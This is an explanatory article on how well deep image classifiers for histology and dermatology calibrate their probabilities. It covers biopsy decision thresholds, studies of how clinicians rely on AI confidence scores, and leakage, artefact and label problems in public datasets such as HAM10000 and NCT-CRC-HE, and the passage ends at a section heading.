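# Calibration of Deep Image Classifiers on Histology and Dermatology Data: Accuracy and Calibration Across Network Architectures

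## Why a diagnosis needs probabilities that can be trusted

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories. In medicine, the picture may be a dermoscopic photograph, which a dermatologist takes through a lit magnifying lens, or a digital scan of a thin slice of tissue. The categories are diagnoses or types of tissue. For much of the past decade, the usual classifier has been a convolutional neural network (CNN), a stack of layers that slide small learned filters across the image. The early layers respond to edges and colours, and the later ones to larger patterns. A CNN assigns a probability to every diagnosis on its list. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often each diagnosis is correct. If a classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the lesions to which it gives an 80% chance of melanoma are melanomas.

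McKenna and Carse (2024) note in *Calibrating Where It Matters* that deep classifiers are often not well calibrated, and that the quality of calibration varies with the architecture (the arrangement of the layers and the connections between them), among other factors. This makes it harder to choose a network, because the most accurate one may not give the most trustworthy probabilities.

### From an image to a list of probabilities

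The last layer of the network produces one raw score for each diagnosis. These scores are the logits, and they can be any number, negative ones included. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that every value is positive and they all add up to one. With K diagnoses and logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of diagnosis k is

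p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a network chooses among only three diagnoses and gives a photograph a logit of 3 for naevus (an ordinary mole), 1 for melanoma and 0.5 for benign keratosis (a harmless scaly growth). The exponentials of these logits are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.6, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 82%, 11% and 7%. For a CNN, "confidence" means only the probability of the first-ranked diagnosis, here 82%. Nothing in the calculation guarantees that this diagnosis is 82% likely to be correct.

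By late 2026, general-purpose conversational AI models can also read medical images, but a CNN can still be more accurate. The dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) compared the two in October in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*. He drew 200 lesions with biopsy results at random from a public collection, half of them cancers or precancers and half harmless. He then fine-tuned Inception v3, a network that Google published in 2015, on 68,011 skin images, which took about twenty minutes. Given six diagnoses to choose from, the CNN correctly classified 125 of the 200 lesions (62%), while GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 84 and Claude Fable 5.1 correctly classified 85 (42% each). When a second guess was allowed, the CNN was correct for 173 lesions, GPT-6 Astra for 134 and Claude Fable 5.1 for 138.

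Some of that lead may arise because the CNN's training images came from the archive of the same collaboration that released the test collection, although Lynch removed the test lesions and all other photographs of the same patients. An old CNN is also not the best specialised tool. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, describes a study by Anriot and colleagues in which 652 physicians worked through a pool of 1,117 cases. A first-generation CNN scored 56.7%, the physicians averaged 65.9%, and a version of PanDerm, a newer and larger dermatology model, scored 72.2% from dermoscopic images alone. Still, a network that anybody can retrain in twenty minutes and run in a phone's browser will remain in use for some time.

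Lynch measured accuracy, not calibration, but he did ask the language models to state their confidence. He shows one thin melanoma that GPT-6 Astra labelled a basal cell carcinoma, a different skin cancer, with 95% confidence. The error is alarming, but a single case cannot show whether a model is well calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives at 95%. Testing calibration at that level requires collecting many answers given at 95% and counting how many were right.

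### Calibration and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the first-ranked diagnosis is correct, so it depends only on how the probabilities are ranked. Doubling the three logits above, to 6, 2 and 1, raises the probability of naevus from 82% to 97.6% and lowers that of melanoma from 11% to 1.8%. Doubling the logits for every image in a test set would leave each first-ranked diagnosis, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. But the two sets of probabilities imply very different risks for the patient, and they cannot both be calibrated.

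A classifier can have either property without the other. If 8% of the lesions at a clinic are melanomas, a classifier that gives every lesion an 8% chance of melanoma is perfectly calibrated for that clinic, but it is useless for identifying which patients are at higher risk. A classifier that is always right but never reports a confidence above 60% is very poorly calibrated.

That second classifier is underconfident, meaning it is right more often than its confidence suggests. An overconfident network is right less often, as when it classifies a batch of images with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right. The same network can be overconfident in one range of confidence and underconfident in another, so comparing its average confidence with its overall accuracy can hide both faults.

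With more than two diagnoses, definitions of calibration differ in which probabilities have to be right. Top-label calibration concerns only the confidence and ignores the probabilities assigned to the other diagnoses. Class-wise calibration considers each diagnosis separately, so that among all images with a 10% score for melanoma, 10% should be melanomas, and likewise for every other class. Canonical calibration, the strictest, requires that among all images given the same full list of probabilities, say 82%, 11% and 7%, the true diagnoses occur in those proportions. (McKenna and Carse call this distribution calibration, and use "confidence calibration" for the top-label version.) Measuring miscalibration takes more care than these definitions suggest, because two images almost never receive exactly the same list.

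All of these definitions concern groups. A single lesion either is or isn't a melanoma, so one patient's biopsy cannot show whether a score of 8% was correct.

### When to take a biopsy

The probability p that a lesion is a melanoma matters because a clinician has to act on it, for example by choosing whether to cut out the lesion for examination or send the patient home. A biopsy of a harmless lesion is a false positive, with a loss C_FP that includes the scar, the laboratory's time and the patient's worry. Sending home a patient with a melanoma is a false negative, with a much larger loss C_FN. Both losses are relative to making the right choice, which has a loss of zero.

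If the doctor takes the biopsy, the cost arises only when the lesion is harmless, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the doctor sends the patient home, the expected cost is p × C_FN. The biopsy is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Collecting the terms in p gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and so the rule is to take the biopsy when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

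Suppose that missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy. Then C_FP is 1, C_FN is 20, and the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At a ratio of 5 the threshold would be about 17%, and at 100 it would be about 1%. Clinics will weigh these harms differently, and McKenna and Carse point out that whoever trains the network usually does not know how its users will weigh them. Calibrated probabilities solve this problem because each clinic can apply its own threshold to the same scores.

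Miscalibrated probabilities can lead to the wrong decision. If a network gives each of 1,000 lesions a 3% probability of melanoma when the true risk is 8%, the rule leads to no biopsies, because 3% is below the 4.8% threshold. The group contains 80 melanomas, and missing them at 20 units each gives a loss of 1,600 units. If the network had given the true risk, the rule would have led to a biopsy of all 1,000 lesions. That would have caught every melanoma and given a loss of 920 units from 920 needless biopsies, so the miscalibration adds 680 units of loss.

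Accuracy would never reveal this problem. Melanoma is far from the top of the list at either 3% or 8%, so if the network ranks the correct harmless diagnosis first for the other 920 lesions, it is right on those and wrong on the same 80 in both cases. Doubling the logits, as in the earlier example, does similar harm to a single patient. It lowers the probability from 11%, which would justify a biopsy, to 1.8%, which would justify sending the patient home, without changing the network's first choice.

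Errors in the other direction cost something too. If the true risk is 3% and the network says 8%, the clinic biopsies all 1,000 lesions, 970 of them needlessly, when leaving them alone would have missed 30 melanomas at a cost of 600 units. That wastes 370 units. But a group with a true risk of 8% and a score of 30% costs this clinic nothing extra, because both numbers lie on the same side of the threshold. (A doctor who repeats the 30% to a patient has, of course, still told the patient something false.)

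McKenna and Carse base their argument on this unevenness. As long as missing a cancer is worse than doing a needless biopsy, the biopsy threshold must be below 50%, so the probabilities below 50% are the ones that need to be accurate. Patients with higher probabilities would have a biopsy at any such threshold. McKenna and Carse trained networks to separate malignant from benign lesions on the ISIC 2019 collection of dermoscopic images. One network, EfficientNet-B7, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on malignant and benign lesions) of 88.0%. Before any correction, its scores below 50% were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, which is large relative to a threshold of 4.8%. Temperature scaling, a correction that divides all the logits by one fitted number, reduced this error to less than one point.

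With seven or eight diagnoses the same logic holds, but a single ratio is no longer enough. The clinic needs a table of losses, with one entry for each combination of action and true diagnosis. For each action, it multiplies each diagnosis's probability by the matching loss and adds up the results, then chooses the action with the lowest total. Because every probability enters the sum, top-label calibration is a weak guarantee for a skin clinic, where the decision to biopsy often depends on a small melanoma probability ranked second or third behind "naevus". Lynch's CNN, for example, ranked melanoma first for only 13 of the 30 melanomas, and it classified 14 of the other 17 as a naevus or a seborrhoeic keratosis, both of which are harmless.

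### Sending doubtful cases to a specialist

A hospital that does not want to work out costs for every decision can accept the network's diagnosis when its confidence is high and pass the remaining cases to a specialist. Suppose the network gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong and the specialist has time to review 200. If 80 of the errors are among the 200 least confident predictions, the specialist could catch those 80. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, those 200 images will contain about 20 errors, the same as 200 images chosen at random.

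Calibration also matters for the cases that a hospital does not refer to a second reader. If the hospital accepts every diagnosis with confidence above 95%, and the confidence is calibrated in that range, fewer than 5% of the accepted diagnoses are wrong. If the network is right only 85% of the time in that range, 15% are wrong, and no second reader will check them. If confidence is too high overall, the hospital can compensate by checking some cases with known diagnoses and raising the cut-off, but no cut-off can separate wrong answers from right ones when both have the same high confidence.

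*Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes the reverse of referral for systems that answer questions about medical images. The clinician examines every case, and the system offers its opinion only above some level of confidence. It withholds the rest because a doctor has to verify every suggestion, and a wrong suggestion made with high confidence may bias the doctor or take extra effort to rule out. Like referral, this approach fails when the system is confident but wrong, because the filter lets those errors through.

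In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) trained a CNN to tell melanomas from naevi, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers quite well. The displayed confidence averaged 71.7% when the network was right and 34.8% when it was wrong. The researchers had rescaled the network's output to run from 0% to 100%, although the first-ranked of two diagnoses always has a probability of at least 50%. If the rescaling was linear, the underlying probabilities averaged about 86% and 67%. On the same assumption, the average confidence over all images was 82.5%, very close to the network's accuracy of 81.9%. This match is a good sign, but it is weaker evidence than a demonstration of calibration.

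Language models that state their confidence in words or on a rating scale have done worse. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each rating its own confidence on a five-point scale. Agreement with a panel of three dermatologists was higher when the models gave higher ratings, but all three models were overconfident throughout. Their ratings also had almost no relation to how difficult the dermatologists found a case, with correlations of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper concludes that referring cases with low confidence ratings would not catch the ones the dermatologists were uncertain about.

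A classifier can be useful even if its confidence doesn't match a doctor's. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* found only a weak correlation between the algorithm's confidence and the dermatologists', and this appeared to be an advantage. On the lesions where dermatologists were least confident, their balanced accuracy was 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the algorithm's was 0.754. Where they were most confident, they outperformed the algorithm, 0.899 to 0.820. For referral, it matters that a classifier gives low confidence scores to the cases it gets wrong, and it is more useful if those differ from the cases the doctor gets wrong.

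### What clinicians do with a stated confidence

The arithmetic so far depends on someone reading the probability and acting on it sensibly. Experiments with doctors give reason to doubt that this happens, and have found errors in both directions.

On average, clinicians diagnose more accurately with a model's support. Maron and colleagues gave each of 12 board-certified dermatologists from German university hospitals a separate set of 100 images, half melanomas and half naevi. The dermatologists first diagnosed the images alone, and later saw them again with their own earlier answer, the CNN's diagnosis and its confidence. Their accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, mostly because they caught more of the melanomas (74.6%, up from 59.4%). In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians saw the PanDerm model's probabilities for all seven diagnoses, and their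 accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.80, with the largest gains among the least skilled. Neither group outperformed the model alone, which scored 81.9% in Maron's study and 0.81 in the PanDerm study.

The dermatologists in Maron's experiment improved because, when they and the CNN disagreed, the CNN was right much more often than it was wrong. In 27% of cases the CNN was right and the dermatologist was wrong, and the dermatologists then switched to the correct answer 46% of the time. In 10% of cases the dermatologist was right and the CNN was wrong, and the dermatologists then gave up the correct answer 39% of the time. They therefore gained about 12 percentage points and lost about 4, which accounts for the improvement. They were hardly more willing to take good advice than bad, and with only 12 readers the difference between 46% and 39% could easily be chance.

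The dermatologists could have made better use of the CNN's displayed confidence, which averaged 65.4% when the CNN was right and the dermatologist wrong, but only 32.9% when the reverse was true. A dermatologist who followed the CNN only when its confidence was high would have avoided many of the switches to a wrong diagnosis. The dermatologists followed this pattern only weakly. In disagreements, the CNN's confidence averaged 63.3% when they switched to its diagnosis and 53.7% when they kept their own.

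Some pathologists in a French study missed a more explicit warning of low confidence. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) asked eight pathologists to grade 115 biopsies from the larynx as normal tissue, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (precancerous change), or invasive carcinoma. Each pathologist read all the slides twice, with and without the AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The AI displayed a confidence score and labelled it "high" or "low". The score was the difference between the two highest probabilities, which differs slightly from the usual meaning of confidence. The pathologists found 88.8% of the carcinomas with the AI and 82.7% without it.

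Pathologists assisted by the model missed the carcinoma in 35 of 312 readings of carcinoma slides, and in 19 of those the model was wrong too. These shared errors came from only six slides, all of which had low confidence scores. Pathologists reading without the AI had recognised the carcinoma on four of the six. The head and neck specialists who erred chose high-grade dysplasia, which is closer to the truth, while less experienced readers followed the model in choosing low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue, a far more dangerous mistake. The low scores therefore marked the slides on which the model was failing, but the readers who most needed the warning did not use it. The researchers suggest making it harder to overlook, for instance with a pop-up alert. Pathologists also graded 15 carcinomas as high-grade dysplasia although the model had classified them correctly, 12 of them with high confidence.

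Smaller studies of other kinds of medical images support the same conclusion. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged pictures of blood cells alongside a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, the experts agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images. High confidence scores raised the clinicians' trust but lowered their accuracy, because they relied on the system too much. Low scores made them slower and less inclined to agree with it. This directly demonstrates the harm an inflated confidence score can do, though the clinicians used the different displays in a fixed order, so practice and fatigue may have affected the comparison.

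A wrong prediction from an AI assistant can make doctors much less accurate. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* reports on pathologists who classified liver cancers with and without an AI assistant. On the hardest cases, they were right 76% of the time without help. With the assistant, they were right 94.7% of the time when its prediction was correct and only 31.0% of the time when it was wrong. On easier cases, a wrong prediction lowered their accuracy from 91.7% to 65.4%. In a pilot study with general practitioners, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, the researchers invented the AI's advice on skin lesions and made some of it wrong on purpose. The wrong advice cut correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence in their own decisions rose by 5.7 points. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues found in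 *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020) that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

Doctors can also ignore correct advice from AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists gave a wrong answer when the AI was right on 1,384 occasions, and they adopted the AI's answer on 139 of them, or 10%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. Maron's dermatologists switched to the correct answer in 46% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, so a single figure for how much doctors defer to AI would be misleading. The amount probably depends on the display, what the doctors have already heard about the system, and the stakes. Most of these doctors were also judging images on a screen, with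 little or no knowledge of the patient. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* uses a design closer to the clinic, in which dermatologists state a melanoma probability for their own patient, from 0% to 100%, before they see the algorithm's score.

Better calibration alone, then, will not guarantee better diagnoses. Readers underused useful warnings from both Maron's CNN and the French laryngeal model. Neither experiment showed doctors the same network before and after its probabilities were corrected, so neither could measure how much calibration itself helps them. The case for calibration rests on the arithmetic of the biopsy threshold and on the evidence that high scores sway people, which means that unjustifiably high scores may mislead doctors.

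How a system presents its reliability also seems to matter. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study that compared five ways of telling 272 participants how well an AI performs. The abstract does not describe the participants as clinicians. Stating the system's overall accuracy, which the paper calls the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Telling people how the system had done on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. A doctor who learns that the network was right on 60 of the last 100 similar lesions can compare that record with the network's confidence for the current patient, which is in effect a calibration check.

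## The tissue and skin-lesion image collections

Testing a classifier's calibration takes thousands of images with known diagnoses. Few research groups can gather that many themselves, so most rely on a handful of public collections. For example, *A Consistent and Differentiable L_p Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko, 2022) compares four CNN architectures on one collection of tissue images and one of skin lesions. The collections' creators decided which cases to include, how many of each kind, and what counted as the correct label. A calibration result depends on these choices, so it holds only for the collection's patients and labels.

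| Collection | Subject | Images | Classes | Size in pixels | Share of the commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kather 2016 | Colorectal tissue | 5,000 | 8 | 150 × 150 | 12.5% (all equal) |
| NCT-CRC-HE | Colorectal tissue | 107,180 | 9 | 224 × 224 | 14% of training images (tumour) |
| PathMNIST | NCT-CRC-HE, shrunk | 107,180 | 9 | 28 × 28 | As above |
| PatchCamelyon | Lymph nodes | 327,680 | 2 | 96 × 96 | 50% |
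| HAM10000 | Pigmented skin lesions | 10,015 | 7 | 600 × 450 | 67% (moles) |
| DermaMNIST | HAM10000, shrunk | 10,015 | 7 | 28 × 28 | 67% (moles) |
| ISIC 2019 | Skin lesions | 25,331 | 8 | Varies | 51% (moles) |

### Tissue images

Kather, Weis and colleagues (2016) introduced the smallest tissue collection in *Multi-class texture analysis in colorectal cancer histology*. They took ten slides of colorectal cancer from a hospital archive in Mannheim, stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the usual purple and pink dyes. They outlined areas of a single tissue type by hand and cut them into square tiles 74 micrometres across. The eight classes, with 625 tiles each, are tumour, simple stroma (supporting tissue), complex stroma (supporting tissue with scattered tumour or immune cells), immune cells, debris, normal glands, fat and empty background.

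Kather, Krisam and colleagues (2019) describe the larger successor, NCT-CRC-HE, in *Predicting survival from colorectal cancer histology slides using deep learning*. The training set has 100,000 patches from 86 slides, and the test set has 7,180 patches from 25 other patients, though later users put the number of test patients at 50. Here too, the researchers outlined regions of pure tissue, so patches that straddle a boundary between tumour and healthy tissue are largely missing. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *MedMNIST v2*, shrank these patches to 28 × 28 pixels to make PathMNIST. They did the same with images from many other medical collections so that anyone could experiment on them without specialist knowledge.

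PatchCamelyon has a simpler task, which is to classify patches from lymph-node slides by whether the central square contains any tumour. Exactly half of the patches are positive, a proportion far from what a pathologist sees on most slides.

Because of that artificial balance, a calibration result may not hold on data with different class proportions. Suppose a laboratory takes a network calibrated on PatchCamelyon and uses it on slides where only 5% of the patches contain tumour. On PatchCamelyon, a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of tumour. That score assumes starting odds of 1 to 1, but the laboratory's starting odds are 1 to 19, so the correct odds for the patch are 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. This holds even if each type of tissue looks the same as it did in PatchCamelyon. The equal classes of Kather 2016 cause the same problem, since real slides don't contain its eight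 classes in equal amounts.

### Skin lesions and the class-frequency baseline

*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes 10,015 photographs taken over twenty years at a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. Moles make up 66.9% of the collection, with 6,705 images. The rest are 1,113 images of melanomas, 1,099 of benign keratoses, 514 of basal cell carcinomas, 327 of actinic keratoses and Bowen's disease (early, non-invasive forms of squamous cell carcinoma), 142 of vascular lesions and 115 of dermatofibromas (harmless firm lumps).

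At least two reviews, *Skin Cancer Detection* and *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, swap the melanoma and mole counts, listing 6,705 melanomas and 1,113 moles.

Suppose a model ignores the photograph and gives every lesion the same probabilities: 66.9% mole, 11.1% melanoma, 11.0% benign keratosis, and so on down to 1.1% dermatofibroma. Like the earlier classifier that gave every lesion an 8% chance of melanoma, this model is perfectly calibrated but useless, and it is calibrated even in the strict canonical sense. It is also right 66.9% of the time, because its top prediction is always "mole". Its melanoma probability is always above the 4.8% threshold worked out earlier, so every patient would get a biopsy.

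A network that scores 74% on these images is thus only seven points more accurate than a model that predicts from class frequencies alone. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* recommends reporting balanced accuracy and similar measures alongside overall accuracy for this reason. The class-frequency model gets every image right in one of the seven classes and every image wrong in the other six, so its balanced accuracy is 14%, a weakness that calibration error alone would not show.

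HAM10000 combines four groups of images, and the diagnoses differ greatly between them. One group of 3,954 images comes from the MoleMax camera system, which the Vienna clinic uses to monitor high-risk patients. In this group, 94% of images show moles and only 24 (0.6%) show melanomas, compared with 15% melanomas in the Queensland group and 20% in the clinic's main digital database. A model that recognised only which group an image came from could output that group's class frequencies and be perfectly calibrated while using no information about the lesions themselves. At the 4.8% threshold, it would spare all the MoleMax patients a biopsy and miss only 24 of the 1,113 melanoma images. Tschandl and colleagues cropped the images to a common size and corrected some of the colours, which may hide some of the differences between cameras, but probably not all of them.

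ISIC 2019, on which McKenna and Carse trained their networks, adds images from other hospitals to HAM10000 and separates squamous cell carcinoma from actinic keratosis. Moles make up about half of its training images, so the same model would score 51% on them. Up to two-fifths of the training images come from HAM10000, so ISIC 2019 is not an independent test for a network trained on HAM10000.

### Leakage between training and test images

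The 10,015 images in HAM10000 show only 7,470 lesions, because 1,956 of the lesions appear in more than one image, taken from different angles or at different magnifications. Images of the same lesion can easily end up in both the training and test sets, which makes the test unfair because the network has seen some of the test cases during training.

Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, obtained DermaMNIST's file lists from its makers and found that the split into training, validation and test sets ignored these repeats. Of the lesions, 641 have images in both the training and the test set, and 1,006 (13.5%) appear in more than one of the three sets. They also looked for repeats not marked in the records, using software to rank all pairs of images by similarity and then inspecting the top 1,000 pairs.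 They found 18 pairs that were filed as different lesions but show the same one, and seven of those pairs were split between the training set and another set.

Leakage can make a network's calibration, as well as its accuracy, look better than it is. A network that has memorised a training photograph of a lesion may classify a test photograph of the same lesion correctly and with very high confidence. Enough such cases will make the network's high confidence look justified, although it might be right much less often at the same confidence on new patients.

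To close the leak, Abhishek and colleagues moved 778 of the 2,005 test images into the training set, leaving 1,227. ResNet-18, a small network, had an accuracy of 82.5% on this corrected version and a published 73.5% on the original, although closing a leak would be expected to lower accuracy. The researchers caution against comparing the two figures, because the corrected version has a larger training set and a different test set. The test may also have become easier. HAM10000 includes only the latest image of each monitored mole, so many ordinary moles appear once and stay in the test set, while lesions with several photographs tend to be moved out. The same network scored 67.6% on a third version, which uses all of HAM10000 for training and takes its test images from a separate set of 1,511.

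Tissue tiles cut from the same slide can leak information between training and test sets. In Kather 2016, the researchers divided the 5,000 tiles at random, so neighbouring tiles from one patient could end up in both sets, with the same dyes, the same scanner settings and often the same tumour. Any other random split of the tiles from those ten slides has this weakness. In the 2019 study, Kather and colleagues' network correctly classified 98.7% of a random 15% of the NCT-CRC-HE training patches but only 94.3% of patches from new patients, more than four times the error rate. Part of the gap may come from other differences between the two batches of slides, but a hospital would also encounter such differences.

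Some images also appear in more than one collection. Abhishek and colleagues cite an earlier audit of the ISIC lesion segmentation challenges, which found that 706 of the 900 training images from 2016 were also in the 2017 and 2018 training sets.

### Colour, compression and very small images

A network can also do well by detecting something other than the disease. Ignatov and Malivenko (2024), in *NCT-CRC-HE*, tested classifiers on that collection using only colour, with no information about cell shape. A simple classifier given each patch's average red, green and blue values classified 53.8% of the test patches correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine classes. With 48 numbers describing the spread of each colour, accuracy rose to 82.2%.

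They also found that many fat and background patches show heavy JPEG compression, which leaves a checkerboard pattern, while debris and normal gland patches show much less. Most background patches are so distorted that they no longer represent anything biological, and almost half of the debris patches in the test set have an artificial blue tint.

Networks rely on these traces to different degrees. When Ignatov and Malivenko severely compressed the test images, the accuracy of the large network DeepCMorph fell from 97.0% to 88.1%, while that of the much smaller EfficientNet-B0 fell only from 97.7% to 96.0%. To isolate the effect of compression, Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*, filtered the images to keep only fine detail, where compression leaves its marks, and trained a classifier on measures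 of image distortion. It classified 33% to 43% of images correctly, depending on how they had standardised the colours. When they kept the coarse structure instead, accuracy was 48% to 57%. They conclude that compression alone cannot explain why some classes are so easy. That seems right, though 33% is still more than double the accuracy of always choosing the most common class.

Standardising the colours does not solve the problem either. Rodrigues and colleagues applied six standardisation methods, and a classifier that used only colour still scored between 77% and 81%, compared with 82% on the untreated images. Converting the images to black and white cut the score to 60%.

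They also measured calibration, which few audits do. On untreated images, an EfficientNet-B0 had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.061 overall, but only 0.022 for fat and 0.024 for background (empty glass). Those two classes make up a fifth of the collection, so a good overall figure may be partly due to good calibration on images that don't require a diagnosis.

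These artefacts don't necessarily harm calibration within the collection. If 95% of blue-tinted images show debris, a network that uses the tint to assign them a 95% probability of debris is calibrated on those images. Its probabilities will be wrong for images from another laboratory where debris isn't blue.

Shrinking the images from 600 × 450 pixels to 28 × 28 leaves 784 pixels out of 270,000, too few to show the fine structures that dermatologists look for. A calibrated network given less detail should be less confident, with probabilities closer to the class frequencies, so this loss does not make a network miscalibrated. But results on the small images are little evidence of how the same architecture would behave on the full photographs.

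The stated resolution can also overstate how much detail an image contains. Abhishek and colleagues found that the makers of DermaMNIST enlarged the 28 × 28 images to 224 × 224 for their own benchmark, but enlarging an image cannot restore lost detail. *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* (2025) lists four sizes for the 2D images in the MedMNIST family, from 28 to 224 pixels across, so readers can no longer tell from the name "DermaMNIST" alone what size of image a network was given.

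### How far to trust the labels

Calibration tests compare a network's probabilities with the labels, so it can be perfectly calibrated to wrong labels. In HAM10000, a pathologist examined the removed lesion for 53.3% of the images. The other labels rest on weaker evidence. Moles were labelled harmless if they did not change over three visits or a year and a half. For other typical harmless lesions, two of the collection's makers had to reach the same diagnosis independently. For a few facial keratoses, the label rests on a scan with a confocal microscope, which shows living skin in nearly cellular detail.

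All of the labels without pathology are benign, so the errors among them are probably missed cancers, such as an occasional melanoma labeled as a mole. These errors barely affect accuracy, but they matter for small probabilities. Suppose that 1% of the lesions in a low-risk group are labeled "melanoma" and another 1% are melanomas labeled benign because nobody removed them. A network calibrated to these labels predicts half the true risk.

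The makers also left out lesions with an ambiguous pathology report, such as a probable mole in which the pathologist could not rule out early melanoma. This makes the labels cleaner, but it removes some of the cases for which a doctor would most want a trustworthy intermediate probability, such as 40% or 60%.

A collection usually records one label for each image, even where experts disagree. Suppose seven out of ten pathologists would call a certain kind of image cancer. If a randomly chosen pathologist labels each such image, about 70% will be labelled "cancer", and a calibrated network should give them a 70% probability of cancer. If the label is instead a majority vote of all ten, all of these images will be labelled "cancer", and the probability should be 100%. A calibration result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the collection's makers settled disagreements.

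Fitzpatrick17k contains 16,577 ordinary photographs of skin disease from two online atlases, and some of their labels are wrong. Two dermatologists reviewed 504 of the images for the collection's makers and judged 3.4% to be mislabelled. Abhishek and colleagues later found 1,425 pairs of nearly identical images, and a manual check confirmed 98% of them as duplicates. In 93 pairs, the two copies were labelled with different diagnoses, so a network that ranks the same diagnosis first for both will be counted as wrong on at least one.

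### How precise a test result can be

Even with perfect labels, a finite test set gives only an estimate of accuracy. If a network is right on a share p of n independent test images, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in that estimate) is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

DermaMNIST has 2,005 test images, so an accuracy of 74% has a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 2,005), or about one percentage point. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 72% to 76%.

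If two networks were tested on separate sets of this size, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. When both classify the same images, only the images that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. Suppose that network A alone is right on 6% of the images and network B alone on 4%. A still leads by two points, but the standard error is now about 0.7, so chance is a much less likely explanation. Calculating this standard error requires both networks' results on each image, not just their overall accuracies.

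The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but photographs of the same lesion are not, and neither are tiles from the same slide. Popordanoska and colleagues trained on 4,000 of the tiles in Kather 2016, which leaves at most 1,000 for testing. At 90% accuracy, 1,000 independent tiles would give a standard error of 0.9 points. If the tiles instead came from ten slides, 100 from each, and correct classifications on the same slide had a correlation of 0.05, the variance would be about 6 times as large (1 + 99 × 0.05). The standard error would then be 2.3 points, the same as for about 170 independent tiles.

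Calibration is harder to estimate than accuracy because it requires measuring accuracy separately at each level of confidence. If 100 test images have a confidence near 80%, the observed accuracy in that group has a standard error of four percentage points, so a gap of three points between confidence and accuracy could be chance. Estimates for rare diagnoses are even less certain. A fifth of HAM10000 contains only about 23 dermatofibromas, and if a network recognises half of them, that proportion has a standard error of ten points.

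Training is also random, so the same architecture trained twice on the same images ends up with different weights. When Abhishek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 three times on their corrected DermaMNIST at 28 × 28 pixels, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A small difference in accuracy between single runs of two networks is therefore weak evidence that one architecture is better.

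### Training, calibration and test images

To correct a network's probabilities, researchers need three separate groups of images. They use the training images to fit the network's weights. They use the calibration images, which many papers call the validation set, to fit corrections such as the temperature and to choose between settings. They use the test images only to measure the final result.

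Training images are unsuitable for fitting the temperature because a large network can classify nearly all of them correctly, with confidence close to 100%. That confidence looks justified on those images, so the fitted temperature would not lower it. Test images are also unsuitable, because fitting to them makes the reported error too low. The effect is small when a single temperature is fitted to 2,000 images, but it can be larger when test images are used to choose the best of many training runs. The original Fitzpatrick17k benchmark had this problem because it used the same images to choose the best stage of training and to report the final accuracy.

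The three groups should also have no patients in common, but neither of the shrunken collections meets this condition. In DermaMNIST, 332 lesions appear in both the training and the validation set. PathMNIST splits the 100,000 patches from the original 86 slides into 89,996 training and 10,004 validation images, while its 7,180 test images come from other patients. A temperature fitted to those validation images is therefore tuned to slides that were probably also used for training. Suppose that a network is right on 98.7% of the validation images and 94.3% of the test images, as in the 2019 study, and that its average confidence is 98.7% on both. It would appear to need no correction on the validation images, yet it would be overconfident by 4.4 percentage points on new patients. Setting aside whole slides or whole patients for calibration would reveal much more of that gap before the final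 test.

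## How calibration error is measured with seven or eight diagnoses

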